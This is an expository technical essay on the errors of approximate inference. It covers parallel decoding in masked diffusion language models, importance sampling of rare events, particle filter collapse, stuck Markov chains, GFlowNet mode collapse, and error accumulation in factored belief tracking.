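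A program could remove the error by checking its draws. It would draw a block from the product Q, accept it with a probability proportional to P/Q, and otherwise try again. An acceptance probability cannot exceed 1, so the average number of attempts is at least the largest value of P/Q. The forward divergence is the average of ln(P/Q), which cannot exceed the logarithm of that largest value. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the average number of attempts is at least e^D, where D is the block's conditional total correlation in nats. The two dog sentences need four attempts on average. A single-step shuffle needs 2,756 for ten names and 43 million for twenty, so writing one name at a time takes far less computation.

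### Results on real models

ParallelBench is a set of 17 tasks that Kang and colleagues built to test parallel writing. Ten involve lists of people in a queue, five involve writing sentences, summaries or paraphrases, and two are puzzles. Their main tests ran LLaDA 1.5, an open masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on queues of three to six people.

When LLaDA 1.5 wrote one token at a time, it replaced a random person almost perfectly but replaced the person at a given position correctly less than half the time. With more tokens per step, accuracy on the random replacement quickly fell below accuracy on the specified one, which stayed about the same. Accuracy on shuffling fell fastest, from near-perfect to zero. Once, with two tokens per step, the model turned Jessica Martin and Tyler Lopez into Jessica Lopez and Tyler Martin. A paraphrase contained "an disrespectful student",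 whose first two words are each plausible alone but ungrammatical together.

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on each queue task, which improved its marginals and fixed the estimation error but not the parallelization error. Its accuracy at one token per step was then close to 100% on every task. It could also now replace a specified person when decoding in parallel, but its accuracy on random replacement and shuffling still fell with more tokens per step.

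Kang and colleagues also compared several models on queues of 15 people and on 4 × 4 Latin squares, grids in which each symbol appears once in every row and column. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Tokens per step | Reverse the queue | Shuffle the queue | Latin square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 1.5 | 2 | 99 | 18 | 35 |
| Dream 7B | 2 | 91 | 87 | 35 |
| Mercury | not disclosed | 100 | 92 | 59 |
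| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 65 | 85 | 88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 100 | 96 | 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1 | 100 | 100 | 98 |

Reversing a queue has only one correct answer, while shuffling and Latin squares have many and so require coordination between words. The three diffusion models at the top all do better at reversing than at shuffling. Comparing models gives weaker evidence than testing a single model, because the models also differ in skill. For example, Llama 3.1 8B fails most Latin squares even though it writes one token at a time.

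Zhong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, ran a broader comparison of eight diffusion models, with up to 100 billion parameters, on 58 benchmarks. The diffusion models did worse than word-by-word models of similar size. Those that came closest wrote text in small blocks, and one of them, OpenPangu-7B-Diffusion, used blocks of four tokens and wrote only one token per step. Zhong and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to lost dependencies between tokens, although differences in training could also contribute. They found that the tokens a 100-billion-parameter model most often wrote together were punctuation, line breaks and stock phrases, which depend little on one another once the context is known.

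### Can the marginals show which words are safe to write together?

Most programs use the marginals to choose which blanks to fill, for example by taking the words with the highest confidence. The marginals can be the same whether or not the words depend on one another, as with the two agreeing bits. They do limit the total correlation, which can be at most the sum of the words' entropies minus the largest one. If the model is certain of all but one word, this limit is zero and writing the words together loses nothing.

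Asadov, Kayumov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?*, tested how well marginals predict the loss in practice. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of two diffusion models, Dream-Coder 7B and LLaDA 8B, and blocks of four adjacent tokens from English prose and Python code. To estimate a block's joint entropy, they revealed its tokens one at a time in 64 random orders and added up the entropies along the way. They then subtracted the result from the sum of the marginal entropies to estimate the total correlation.

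On three of the four models, the best predictor based on marginals had a typical error of 0.74 to 1.17 bits. A baseline that always predicted half the upper limit had errors 1.8 to 3.7 times as large. Most of the predictor's accuracy still came from the limit, because the loss in real text tended to stay close to half of it. In the simple list tasks, an error of one bit would mean misjudging the chance of a valid answer by a factor of two.

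The losses were large. They averaged about 5 bits per block on these three models when everything from the start of the block onward was still blank, as it is when a model continues a prompt. If every step lost that much, a 128-token continuation written four adjacent tokens at a time would lose about 160 bits. Real programs usually choose tokens that are safer to write together, so they should lose less.

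The fourth model, the instruction-tuned Dream-Coder, had prediction errors of 1.62 and 1.84 bits in the two settings, mainly because of its errors on prose. A diffusion model's distributions for its blanks may not fit any single joint distribution. When they don't, filling the same blanks in a different order can produce different probabilities, so there is no unique correct answer and the inference error depends on which order serves as the reference. Asadov and colleagues compared their estimates with the divergence from word-by-word sampling, averaged over orders. For the two base models, the estimates were typically 0.4 to 1.1 bits too low on prose and when the rest of the text was blank. For the instruction-tuned Dream-Coder on prose, they were 4.4 to 5.6 bits too low, which made them too inaccurate to measure the inference error.

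In all 24 comparisons, rules for choosing safe groups predicted the loss better when they averaged or summed over the whole block than when they used only its least certain word. However, the experiment scored fixed blocks and did not test whether a program using the better rules would write better text.

### What the remedies recover, and what they cost

Writing fewer words per step is the most reliable remedy, but it is slower. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests on Wikipedia text, increasing a standard diffusion model's steps from 4 to 32 raised its time per sequence from 2.0 to 15.9 milliseconds and lowered the perplexity of its output from 1,304 to 214. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text.

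A better schedule can save some of this time by choosing which words to write together. On ParallelBench, writing every word above a confidence threshold balanced speed and accuracy better than writing a fixed number per step, if the threshold was cautious. The best threshold varied between questions. When Kang and colleagues used the correct answers to pick it for each question, the program was both more accurate and much faster, a combination no existing schedule could match. For shuffling and random replacement, filling a fixed number of blanks chosen at random worked better than filling those where the model was most confident.

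*Domino* keeps the large steps but restores some of the dependencies within them. A small added network lets each new word depend on the previous word written in the same step, while the first still comes from its marginal. This removes the part of the loss due to information shared by neighbouring new words, which is the whole loss in the dog example. On the Wikipedia text, it cut the 4-step perplexity from 1,304 to 589 and added 58% to the sampling time. At 32 steps it added only 6%, but there was less room for improvement. Across three collections of text, it reduced 4-step perplexity by a factor of 1.7 to 3.8, and the output remained almost as varied.

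For small molecules written as strings of symbols, Domino raised the share of valid outputs generated in 4 steps from 25% to 38%. Most were still invalid, perhaps because brackets and ring markers must match across long distances. A chain that links only neighbours cannot capture every rule. For example, if eight fair bits must satisfy a parity rule, any two neighbours are still independent, so Domino would recover none of the dependence among the bits.

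A model can be trained to change words it has already written. Zhong and colleagues did this with a 16-billion-parameter model and tested it on 11 benchmarks. A separate editing pass after each step raised its average score from 71.5 to 73.3 but cut the tokens per network run from 3.3 to 1.1. Editing and writing in the same pass gave 72.6 at almost the original speed, and a faster setting gave 68.9 at 6.0 tokens per run. The gains came from a single benchmark of graduate-level science questions. Without it, the model averages 75.8 both originally and with separate editing passes, and 75.2 with combined passes.

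Editing several words at once can also repeat the original mistake. Suppose two bits must agree but currently read 01. If the program edits both together, each bit copies the other's old value, and the result is 10, so they still disagree. Zhong and colleagues prove that repeated editing reaches the correct distribution under strong conditions, including that the words edited together are independent given the rest of the text. Zhang and colleagues show that blanking out words and drawing them again offers no guarantee if the new draws can still produce impossible combinations. Kang and colleagues found no significant improvement from two such methods on the ParallelBench queue tasks they tried.

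Asking the model to reason step by step helped on those tasks, because the model made some of the choices in the intermediate text before writing the final list. But it also used eight times as many output tokens, which cancels much of the benefit of writing in parallel.

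## When do sampling methods miss what matters?

Sampling methods do not need to assume that variables are independent. Each sample includes a value for every variable, so a large enough collection of samples reproduces every dependency between them. Errors come from combinations that no sample contains, which may include the rare joint event on which a decision depends.

### Events that never appear

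In plain Monte Carlo, a program draws n combinations independently from the distribution, counts how many include the event, and divides the count by n. If the event has probability p, the typical error is √(p(1 − p)/n). This error does not depend on the number of variables, so the method works as well for 600 diseases as for four gates, provided the program can draw from the distribution.

A tiny absolute error in a rare event's probability can be a large relative error. An event with a probability of one in a million has a (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000, or about 90%, chance of never appearing in 100,000 independent samples, in which case the program estimates its probability as zero. In about 9% of runs the event appears once, and the estimate is 1 in 100,000, which is ten times too high. The estimates are right on average, but no single run can give the right answer. Reducing the typical relative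 error to 10% would take 100 million samples.

If an event never appears in 100,000 independent samples, its probability is unlikely to be higher than 3 in 100,000, because an event with that probability would appear at least once in 95% of such runs. But if the true probability is 1 in a million, this limit is 30 times the true value.

Samples can give good estimates of how likely individual events are but miss how likely they are to occur together. Suppose two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 cases. In 100,000 samples, each fails about 100 times, enough to estimate each rate to within about 10%. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail together once in a million cases, so the samples will probably contain no joint failure. If a shared cause makes joint failure ten times as likely, the chance that the samples contain none is still 37%.

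### Right on average, too low in most runs

When a program cannot draw from the target distribution P, it can use importance sampling, which draws from an easier distribution Q, called the proposal. The program gives each draw x a weight w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), multiplies the quantity of interest at x by this weight, and averages the results. If it knows P only up to a constant factor, it divides the weighted sum by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of draws.

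The weights make the estimate right on average for any proposal that covers the target, but individual runs can be far off, as an example from Chatterjee and Diaconis shows. The target is 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and the proposal is 100 tosses of a fair coin. The program estimates the total probability of the target, so the correct answer is 1.

A sequence with 70 heads is typical of the target and has a weight of about 3,700, but a fair coin gives 70 or more heads only once in about 25,000 sequences. In 65% of runs with 1,000 draws, no sequence has more than 66 heads, and the estimates from those runs average 0.22. The other 35% of runs average 2.4, which brings the overall average to 1. A single run will therefore probably give an estimate that is much too low.

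### How many samples are enough?

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that importance sampling needs about exp(D) draws, where D is the forward KL divergence D(P‖Q) in nats. Let Y be a draw from the target. With n = exp(D + t) draws, for any t ≥ 0, the average absolute error is at most

‖f‖ × (e^(−t/4) + 2√Pr[ln w(Y) > D + t/2]),

where ‖f‖ is the root mean square of the quantity of interest under P. With only exp(D − t) draws, the chance that an estimate of the total probability reaches even 1 − δ is at most

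e^(−t/2) + Pr[ln w(Y) ≤ D − t/2] / (1 − δ).

Both bounds are useful when ln w(Y) usually falls close to its average, D. This is common in large systems, because ln w is then often a sum of many small terms.

Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, explains the limit intuitively. The KL divergence between n weights and equal weights is at most ln n, reached when one draw has all the weight. So n draws from the proposal, however they are weighted, cannot represent a target much more than ln n nats from the proposal. With too few draws, the estimate of at least one of two test quantities is wrong with probability at least one half. This result does not require the assumption about ln w.

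Small mismatches can therefore require a very large number of draws when there are many variables. If each of 200 independent variables contributes 0.1 nats, the total is 20 nats, which requires about exp(20), or 485 million, draws. A mismatch of 0.1 nats is modest, and arises when a coin lands heads 72% of the time but the proposal treats it as fair. The estimate is rough because ln w typically varies by about 6 nats around its average in this case, and the range from 14 to 26 nats corresponds to between 1.2 million and 196 billion draws. Halving the mismatch per variable reduces the estimate to exp(10), or about 22,000 draws.

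Dividing by the sum of the weights does not solve the problem. With 3,000 draws in the 200-coin example, there is about a 98% chance that none of the sampled sequences has more than 130 heads. When that happens, the program gives "130 heads or fewer" a probability of exactly 1, although the true probability is about 2%.

The choice of proposal matters more than the number of combinations. Chatterjee and Diaconis consider paths across an n × n grid that go only up or right, with every path equally likely under the target. Under the proposal, a fair coin toss decides each step until the path reaches the far edge. When n is 1,000, there are about 10^600 paths, but exp(D) is only about 14.

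Variational inference usually produces factorized approximations, which can be poor proposals. For the two Gaussian quantities with a correlation of 0.9, the forward KL divergence from the target is 0.83 nats for the product of the correct marginals and 3.4 nats for the product that minimizes the reverse divergence. With ten independent pairs, these figures would rise to 8.3 and 34 nats.

### Aiming at a rare event

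A well-chosen proposal distribution can make a rare event's probability easy to estimate. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the number of draws needed for an event A depends on the KL divergence from the target distribution conditioned on A to the proposal. The chance of at least 90 heads in 100 fair tosses is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, too small for plain Monte Carlo to estimate in practice. If the proposal is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the divergence is only 1.6 nats, and about 500 draws give a typical relative error of 10%.

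This works only if the designer knows which outcomes to sample more often. Suppose the event is at least 90 heads or at least 90 tails, which is twice as likely as at least 90 heads alone. The same proposal produces 90 or more tails with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁷⁸, and such a draw would have a weight of about 10⁶⁰. The estimate is right on average only because of these draws, which will never occur in practice. Every run therefore gives about half the correct answer, while the spread of the draws suggests an error of only 10%.

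A standard method shifts the proposal distribution towards the single most likely way for a rare event to happen. In *Beyond exponential tilting*, Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) show that this method's relative error still grows as the event becomes rarer, because it ignores the shape of the event's boundary. Using improved proposals that account for this shape, they estimated probabilities as low as 5 × 10⁻²⁰³ in one simulated system with 100,000 trajectories. However, their guarantees require a smooth boundary and one dominant route to the event, which they note is hard to verify when there are many variables. If the chosen route is not dominant, the method can do worse than plain Monte Carlo. The same difficulty arises in estimating how often a language model fails in a rare way, when the model can fail by several routes.

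### Checks that use the same draws

Programs often estimate the error of importance sampling by calculating the variance from the draws themselves. In the example with 70% heads, Chatterjee and Diaconis found that this estimated error was generally misleading and unstable in runs of up to a million draws. If the draws with large weights are missing, the remaining weights are all small and the variance looks small too.

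They also prove that, for any tolerance, there is a number of draws by which the check will very probably pass, however hard the problem is. For a tolerance of 0.1, that number is about 10^303, which is too large to matter in practice. But the result shows that the check does not measure how hard the problem is, and the coin example shows that this failure occurs at realistic sample sizes.

They suggest instead measuring the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated runs. If one draw provides much of the total, the program needs more draws. This check detected the problem in the coin example, but it can also fail. Suppose the target puts half its probability on one of a million hypotheses and spreads the rest evenly, while the proposal treats all million as equally likely. A run of 10,000 draws misses the important hypothesis 99% of the time. When it does, all the weights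 are equal, so the check gives the best possible result.

### When one particle takes all the weight

Particle filters use importance sampling to follow a changing situation, such as the position of a target or the state of the atmosphere. Each particle is a complete guess about the present state. Fearnhead and Künsch (2017), in *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation*, describe the basic version, which repeats three steps. The program resamples the particles, copying each with probability proportional to its weight. It then moves each copy forward by drawing a next state from the model. Finally, it reweights each particle by the probability of the new observation if that particle were correct.

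Without resampling, nearly all the weight ends up on a few particles after a few rounds. Resampling adds some random error to the current estimate but directs later computation towards plausible states. Resampling cannot create a good particle if the filter has none.

In many dimensions, a single observation can be enough to cause collapse. *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited* (Bengtsson, Bickel and Li, 2008) proves that the largest weight converges to one as the number of particles n and the number of dimensions d both grow, if ln n grows more slowly than the cube root of d. This general result covers a single update in models where the observation errors are independent across dimensions. When the prior and the errors are both Gaussian, collapse occurs whenever ln n grows more slowly than d itself, so the number of particles must grow at least exponentially with the number of dimensions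 to avoid collapse.

This happens because a particle's log weight is a sum of d terms, one for each dimension, so the differences between particles' log weights grow like √d. The weights are exponentials of these sums, so in a large system the best particle can easily have thousands of times the weight of the second best.

Bengtsson and colleagues simulated this with a standard Gaussian prior and Gaussian errors of equal variance. They increased the number of particles as d^2.5, but the largest weight still moved towards one as d grew. The KL divergence from the posterior to the prior, averaged over observations, is (d/2) ln 2, so by Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem the filter needs about 2^(d/2) particles, which eventually grows faster than d^2.5.

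| Dimensions | Particles in the simulation | Particles needed, about |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 316 | 32 |
| 50 | 17,676 | 34 million |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1.1 quadrillion |

Errors with heavier tails did not prevent collapse in their simulations, although it was slower for one type.

Collapse makes the filter extremely overconfident. In the simulated problem, the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.71 in each dimension. A filter with all its weight on one particle has a standard deviation of zero and assigns every statement about the state a probability of 0 or 1. After resampling, almost all the particles are copies of the same guess. If the model's next step is random, the copies spread out again and the filter appears less collapsed, but they all come from one guess. If the particles contain an unknown constant, such as a fixed rate in the model, the copies never differ in that value.

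*Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions* (Bickel, Li and Bengtsson, 2008) shows that in Gaussian models, whether the filter collapses depends on the effective dimension rather than the number of variables alone. The effective dimension is the sum of the prior variances of the observed quantities, measured relative to the observation error. If this sum stays finite as the system grows, the filter does not collapse. If it grows without limit but slowly, collapse can be much slower than the number of dimensions suggests. For example, if the variances are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, a million dimensions have an effective dimension of only about 14.

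### A random walk that stays in one group

Markov chain Monte Carlo draws samples by taking a random walk through the combinations. In the most common version, the program starts from any hypothesis and proposes a small random change, such as switching one fault on or off. If the new hypothesis is more probable, the program moves there. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the new hypothesis's probability divided by the current one's. It records its position after every step, even if it has not moved. The program uses only ratios, so it never has to calculate the total probability of the evidence. In the long run, it visits each hypothesis in proportion to its probability, provided it can reach every hypothesis from every other.

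A sampling method that is accurate in the long run may take too long to get there. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) notes that when the probable hypotheses form small, widely separated groups, the time needed to move between groups can grow exponentially. The ten agreeing bits are an extreme case. A walk that changes one bit at a time can never get from all 0s to all 1s, because every state in between has zero probability. If it starts at all 0s, it will estimate that each bit has zero probability of being 1, when the correct probability is one half.

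Less extreme cases are almost as bad. Suppose two groups of hypotheses each have close to half the probability, and the only route between them passes through a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion. A walk of a million steps that starts at a typical member of one group has at most about a 0.2% chance of reaching that hypothesis.

Such a walk can look as if it has converged. It explores its own group thoroughly, so its running averages settle and the first half of the run agrees with the second. But its answers are accurate for a posterior that contains only that group, so it gives a probability of zero to any fault that occurs only in the other group.

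Running several walks from different starting points is a better test, because their results will differ if they settle in different groups. But the test fails if they all settle in the same group. If only 1% of starting points lead to the second group, four walks will all miss it 96% of the time, even if it has half the total probability.

### Samplers that learn to build hypotheses

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, avoids this kind of walk by building every sample from scratch. Its neural network learns to construct hypotheses piece by piece, generating each complete hypothesis with probability proportional to a score called the reward. If the reward is the prior probability of a hypothesis times the probability of the data under it, the samples come from the posterior.

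*Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to graphs whose arrows show which variables directly depend on which. Such graphs can represent causal hypotheses and must not contain loops of arrows. The system, DAG-GFlowNet, starts with no arrows. At each step the network either stops or adds one arrow, and a filter rules out any arrow that would close a loop.

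Training adjusts the network until a balance condition holds for every graph G and every graph G′ that has one more arrow:

R(G′) × B(G | G′) × S(G) = R(G) × F(G′ | G) × S(G′).

Here R is the reward, F is the network's probability of adding that arrow, and S is its probability of stopping. B is a fixed probability of stepping back from G′ to G, usually one divided by the number of arrows in G′. It corrects for the many orders in which the same graph can be built, about 3.6 million for a graph with ten arrows. If the condition holds everywhere, the network samples each graph in proportion to its reward.

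The simplest case has two variables, X and Y. Suppose the graph with no arrow has a reward of 2, and the graphs X → Y and Y → X each have a reward of 1. The network should stop immediately with probability 1/2 and add each arrow with probability 1/4. For X → Y, both sides of the condition equal 1/2, since the left side is 1 × 1 × 1/2 and the right side is 2 × 1/4 × 1.

With more variables, the program can't check every pair of graphs, so it trains on pairs it reaches while building graphs, with some random choices added for exploration. *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) describes how this differs from Markov chain methods, which keep correcting their proposals against the target. A GFlowNet learns to sample directly, and the guarantee applies only if training reaches an exact optimum.

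### Agreement on five variables

Deleu and colleagues tested DAG-GFlowNet on graphs with five variables, the largest size for which they could list every possible graph (there are 29,281). They generated 20 random networks, drew 100 data points from each, and calculated the exact posteriors. They then compared DAG-GFlowNet's estimates with the exact probabilities that a particular arrow is present, that a path of arrows leads from one variable to another, and that one variable belongs to the set that shields another from the rest of the graph. The estimates correlated strongly with the exact values for all three.

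*Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (Deleu, Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to sample the strengths of the dependencies along with the graph. It reports a similar test of the new system, JSP-GFN, on another 20 datasets. The table shows how closely several methods matched the exact arrow probabilities.

| Method | Typical error | Correlation with exact values |
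|---|---|---|
| JSP-GFN | 0.018 | 0.998 |
| BCD Nets (variational) | 0.215 | 0.819 |
| VBG (GFlowNet with variational inference) | 0.237 | 0.816 |
| DiBS (variational) | 0.312 | 0.737 |
| Markov chain, Metropolis–Hastings version | 0.357 | 0.067 |

These results show that a trained sampler can learn a small posterior well, and that other methods can fail even on five variables. But the test compares only the probabilities of arrows, paths and similar features, not those of whole graphs or of two arrows appearing together.

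The search gets much harder as graphs get larger. There are about 4 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs on ten variables and 2 × 10⁷² on twenty. Training can cover a substantial part of the possible graphs on five variables but almost none of those on twenty, where the network has to extrapolate from the graphs it has seen.

The checks also become weaker. With 20 variables, the 2023 study compared the log probability that JSP-GFN gives to each of its own samples with the log reward. A perfect sampler produces a straight line with a slope of one, and JSP-GFN came close. Deleu and colleagues conclude that the approximation seems accurate "at least around the modes it captures". That qualification matters because a sampler that reproduces half of the posterior perfectly and never visits the other half also produces a line with a slope of one. The line is higher by ln 2, but nobody can detect the shift without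 knowing the total probability of the data, which is too hard to calculate.

More data can make the posterior harder to approximate, because the posterior concentrates on a few graphs and adding one arrow can change the reward enormously. On 4,200 measurements of 11 proteins in human cells, the slope was no longer close to one, and JSP-GFN appeared to underestimate the probabilities of its samples. The fit was much better with a random subset of 100 measurements. Training DAG-GFlowNet had posed the same difficulty in the 2022 study. Deleu and colleagues also suspected that the network was underfitting on graphs with 50 variables.

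One comparison on the protein data extends beyond five variables, because an exact algorithm can calculate the arrow probabilities without listing every graph. The score is the chance that a method gives a higher probability to an arrow in the accepted protein network than to one outside it. The exact posterior scored 0.816, DAG-GFlowNet 0.700 and a Markov chain method 0.665. All three use essentially the same kind of model, so much of the gap is probably inference error. However, the accepted network may be incomplete, so the scores do not directly measure distance from the exact posterior.

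A set of samples can also look varied or certain for the wrong reasons. On another part of the protein data, 1,000 samples from BCD Nets contained only two different graphs. DiBS produced many more, but some had very low scores and 1.5% contained loops. DAG-GFlowNet found a varied set of good graphs, but its best graph scored lower than the best one a Markov chain found. The lower score does not prove that DAG-GFlowNet missed an important group of graphs, because even the best graph may have a small share of the posterior.

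### Hypotheses that training never finds

GFlowNets can miss groups of good hypotheses. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) illustrates this with a single chain of states. At each state the sampler either stops or moves on, and a high reward lies at the far end. A GFlowNet trained only on its own samples fails to learn the correct distribution in a reasonable time, because it has to reach the end before it can learn about the reward there. If it starts with an even chance of stopping at each state, it passes 30 states in a row only about once in a billion attempts.

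The same arithmetic applies to graphs. According to *Mixture of GFlowNets* (2026), reaching a missed group becomes exponentially harder as the number of improbable steps on the way to it grows. The training error can still appear to have converged, because the program measures it on hypotheses that the sampler visits. A Markov chain that explores only one group has the same weakness.

Besides missing groups, a trained sampler may draw too many samples from a region it has already learned well while misrepresenting other regions of high probability. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) shows this with a GFlowNet trained on a pattern of rings. Adding random steps during training did not prevent it.

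Most remedies change where the training examples come from. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents* trains a second sampler to find where the main one still has large errors. *Reinforced sequential Monte Carlo for amortised sampling* (2025) reviews methods that use Monte Carlo searches to find examples, which can improve coverage. *Mixture of GFlowNets* trains several samplers that exchange data. The aim is for them to miss different groups, so that a group is lost only if every sampler misses it. Samplers that start from different random settings can still settle on the same groups when they learn from the same reward, so agreement between independently trained samplers is weak evidence that they have found everything important.

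## Do errors pile up as beliefs are updated over time?

Whether errors build up as a system tracks a changing situation depends mainly on how much the situation changes at random. Random change makes the past less relevant, along with any mistakes the system made about it.

Each update has three stages. The tracker first uses a model of how the situation changes to predict the next state from its current belief state. It then conditions on a new observation, which raises the probability of the states that make it likely. The exact result usually contains too many dependencies to store, so the tracker simplifies it, typically by keeping the marginals of a few groups of variables and treating the groups as independent. For freeway traffic, Boyen and Koller suggest keeping a separate belief about each vehicle. The next update starts from the simplified belief.

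### Why independent parts become dependent

Boyen and Koller (1999), in *Exploiting the Architecture of Dynamic Systems*, point out that any two variables will eventually share a past influence, unless the system splits into parts that never interact. For example, two cars that have never been near each other may both have slowed down for the same accident, which makes their speeds dependent. Observations add more dependencies, as in the four-gate circuit, where one current had several possible explanations.

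*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) proves that if each observation carries separate information about each part, a belief that starts as a product of independent parts remains one. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) proves a similar result for two agents that respond to each other.

Shared noise is enough to break the condition. Suppose a message reports two bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and 20% of messages are random. After the message "1, 1", each bit has a 10% chance of being 0. Multiplying the marginals gives a 1% chance that both are 0, but the correct figure is 5%, because a random message makes both reports uninformative.

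Neural networks may adopt this kind of simplification without anyone designing it. Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the combined output of five hidden processes. An exact joint belief about all five processes would have needed 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs needed 10. Without noise, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's internal activity. When random messages were mixed in as noise, separate beliefs became less accurate, but the networks still used about 10 dimensions early in training. They added more later if the noise was heavy, but kept the separate beliefs if it was light. The networks were small and trained on artificial data, so large language models may behave differently.

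### Why old errors fade

Boyen and Koller's main result, from 1998, uses the mixing rate g. To find it, take any two starting states, compare the probabilities they give to each possible next state, and add up the smaller of each pair. The mixing rate is the lowest total for any two starting states:

g = min over i, k of Σ_j min[T(j | i), T(j | k)],

where T(j | i) is the probability of moving from state i to state j. Suppose a sound component fails with probability 0.1 at each step, and a faulty one is repaired with probability 0.3. Whichever state it starts in, the component has at least a 0.3 chance of being sound next and at least a 0.1 chance of being faulty, so g is 0.4.

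If P is the exact belief and Q the approximate one, and P′ and Q′ are the same beliefs after a random step, then

D(P′‖Q′) ≤ (1 − g) D(P‖Q).

For any given P and Q, Boyen and Koller's proof splits the step into two stages that together have the same effect. In the first, the system jumps to a special reset state with probability g and otherwise stays where it is. In the second, it moves to its next state, and if it is in the reset state, the probabilities for that move don't depend on where it started. After the first stage, both beliefs give the reset state probability g, so the divergence is exactly (1 − g) D(P‖Q). The second stage cannot increase it, because applying the same random process to two distributions never makes them easier to tell apart.

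Conditioning on an observation does not increase the divergence either, on average over the observations that may arrive. If each simplification adds at most e, the newest error contributes e, the one before it (1 − g)e, and so on:

e + (1 − g)e + (1 − g)²e + … ≤ e/g.

When e is 0.01 nats and g is 0.4, the expected error never exceeds 0.025 nats, however long the tracker runs. If earlier errors didn't fade, the total could reach 10 nats after 1,000 steps.

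The theorem applies to any method of simplifying a belief, but the tracker cannot measure e directly, because e is the increase in divergence from the exact belief, which the tracker does not have. A simplification increases the divergence by at most e if it divides no state's probability by more than exp(e). Particle filters may not keep e small in large systems. *How to Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (Surace, Kutschireiter and Pfister, 2017) found in a linear example that the time before a particle filter's weights collapse is roughly inversely proportional to the number of dimensions.

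### Twenty bits that mix well one at a time

The mixing rate can be far lower for a combination than for its parts. Boyen and Koller consider N independent bits, each of which flips with probability d at every step. A single bit has a mixing rate of 2d, but the rate for all N together is at most (4d)^(N/2). With d = 0.05 and N = 20, the rate is 0.1 for one bit and at most about 1 in 10 million for all 20. The limit on the accumulated error therefore rises from 10 times e to at least about 10 million times e.

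The worst case arises when the approximate belief treats the bits as linked. Suppose every bit is 0, but the tracker assigns equal probability to all 0s and all 1s. For these two starting points to reach the same state in one step, each bit must flip from one or the other, so at least ten bits must flip at once from one of them. The error starts at 0.69 nats and barely changes in the first step. It fades later, as each bit's value depends less on its starting value, and is below 0.005 nats after 40 steps. The theorem overestimates the error here because it assumes that every step could be as bad as the worst one.

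Treating the bits as independent introduces new errors, but it also lets a tracker recover the good rate, which helps remove old errors. Boyen and Koller prove that if the parts of a system evolve independently and the approximate belief treats them as independent, the whole system mixes at least as fast as its slowest part. This holds even if the exact belief contains many dependencies.

When the parts interact, the rate falls to (g/r)^q, where g is now the lowest rate among the parts, r is the maximum number of parts that any part depends on, and q is the maximum number that any part influences. Both counts include the part itself. If g is 0.1 and r and q are both 2, the rate is 0.0025 and the error limit is 400 times e. Influencing many parts lowers the rate more than depending on many does, because information about a part survives if it has affected even one of the others.

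Later work has adapted this bound. *Factored Filtering of Continuous-Time Systems* (2012) derives a rate that is inversely proportional to the number of variables but does not depend on how densely they are connected. *Exploiting Causality for Selective Belief Filtering in Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2014) uses a separate mixing rate for each action an agent can take.

The 1999 paper examines the other half of the bound, the error from each simplification. This error is the sum of the mutual informations between the groups that the tracker separates. Mutual information measures how strongly two groups depend on each other, so the error is small if the groups interact weakly. Suppose two cars have ten possible states each, and a change in one car's state can shift at most 1% of the probability over the other's next state. A single step then creates at most 0.14 nats of dependence between them.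 The paper measures the error relative to the tracker's own belief before simplification, and argues only informally that the error relative to the exact belief is similar.

When two cars interact strongly, such as when one makes an emergency stop in front of the other, Boyen and Koller propose tracking them jointly until the dependence has faded. If each car has a mixing rate of 0.1, the bound on the original dependence is multiplied by 0.9² at each step, falling to about 1.5% of its initial value after 20 steps. This works only if the tracker can detect the interaction when it happens.

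### Traffic and water-plant experiments

Boyen and Koller tested their tracker in 1998 on models of freeway traffic and a water purification plant, both small enough to track exactly for comparison. They drew the observations from the same models the tracker used, so the tests measured only inference error.

The traffic model has ten variables in two weakly interacting groups of five. Over 1,000 steps, treating the groups as independent was about 15 times faster than exact tracking. The error averaged 0.0007 nats, with occasional spikes up to 0.065, and did not grow during the run. On the water model, with three groups and 3,000 steps, tracking was about 31 times faster and the error averaged 0.006 nats. It stayed below 0.06 apart from one peak of 0.14. Letting the groups overlap preserved more dependencies, which cut the average error to 0.0015 and the peak to 0.018. This was still 13 times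 faster than exact tracking.

Boyen and Koller also compared three ways of grouping the traffic variables, averaging the error over eight runs.

| Group sizes | Computed lower bound on the mixing rate | Average error, nats | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 4 in 100 million | 0.0006 | 15 |
| 3, 2, 4, 1 | 7 in 100 million | 0.015 | 20 |
| 3, 3, 4 | 4 in 10 billion | 0.13 | 20 |

The second grouping splits the two groups of five into smaller groups. The third does not follow the model's structure. It is slightly faster than the first, but its error is more than 200 times as large.

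The theory ranked the groupings correctly, but the error limit it guarantees is too loose to be useful. With a mixing bound of 4 in 100 million, the limit is 25 million times the error that each simplification adds. If each simplification added only 0.0001 nats, the limit would be 2,500 nats. Even a tracker that ignored all evidence and treated a million states as equally likely could never be more than 14 nats from the truth. The small errors in these tests are therefore an experimental finding about two models, and the theorem does not explain their size.

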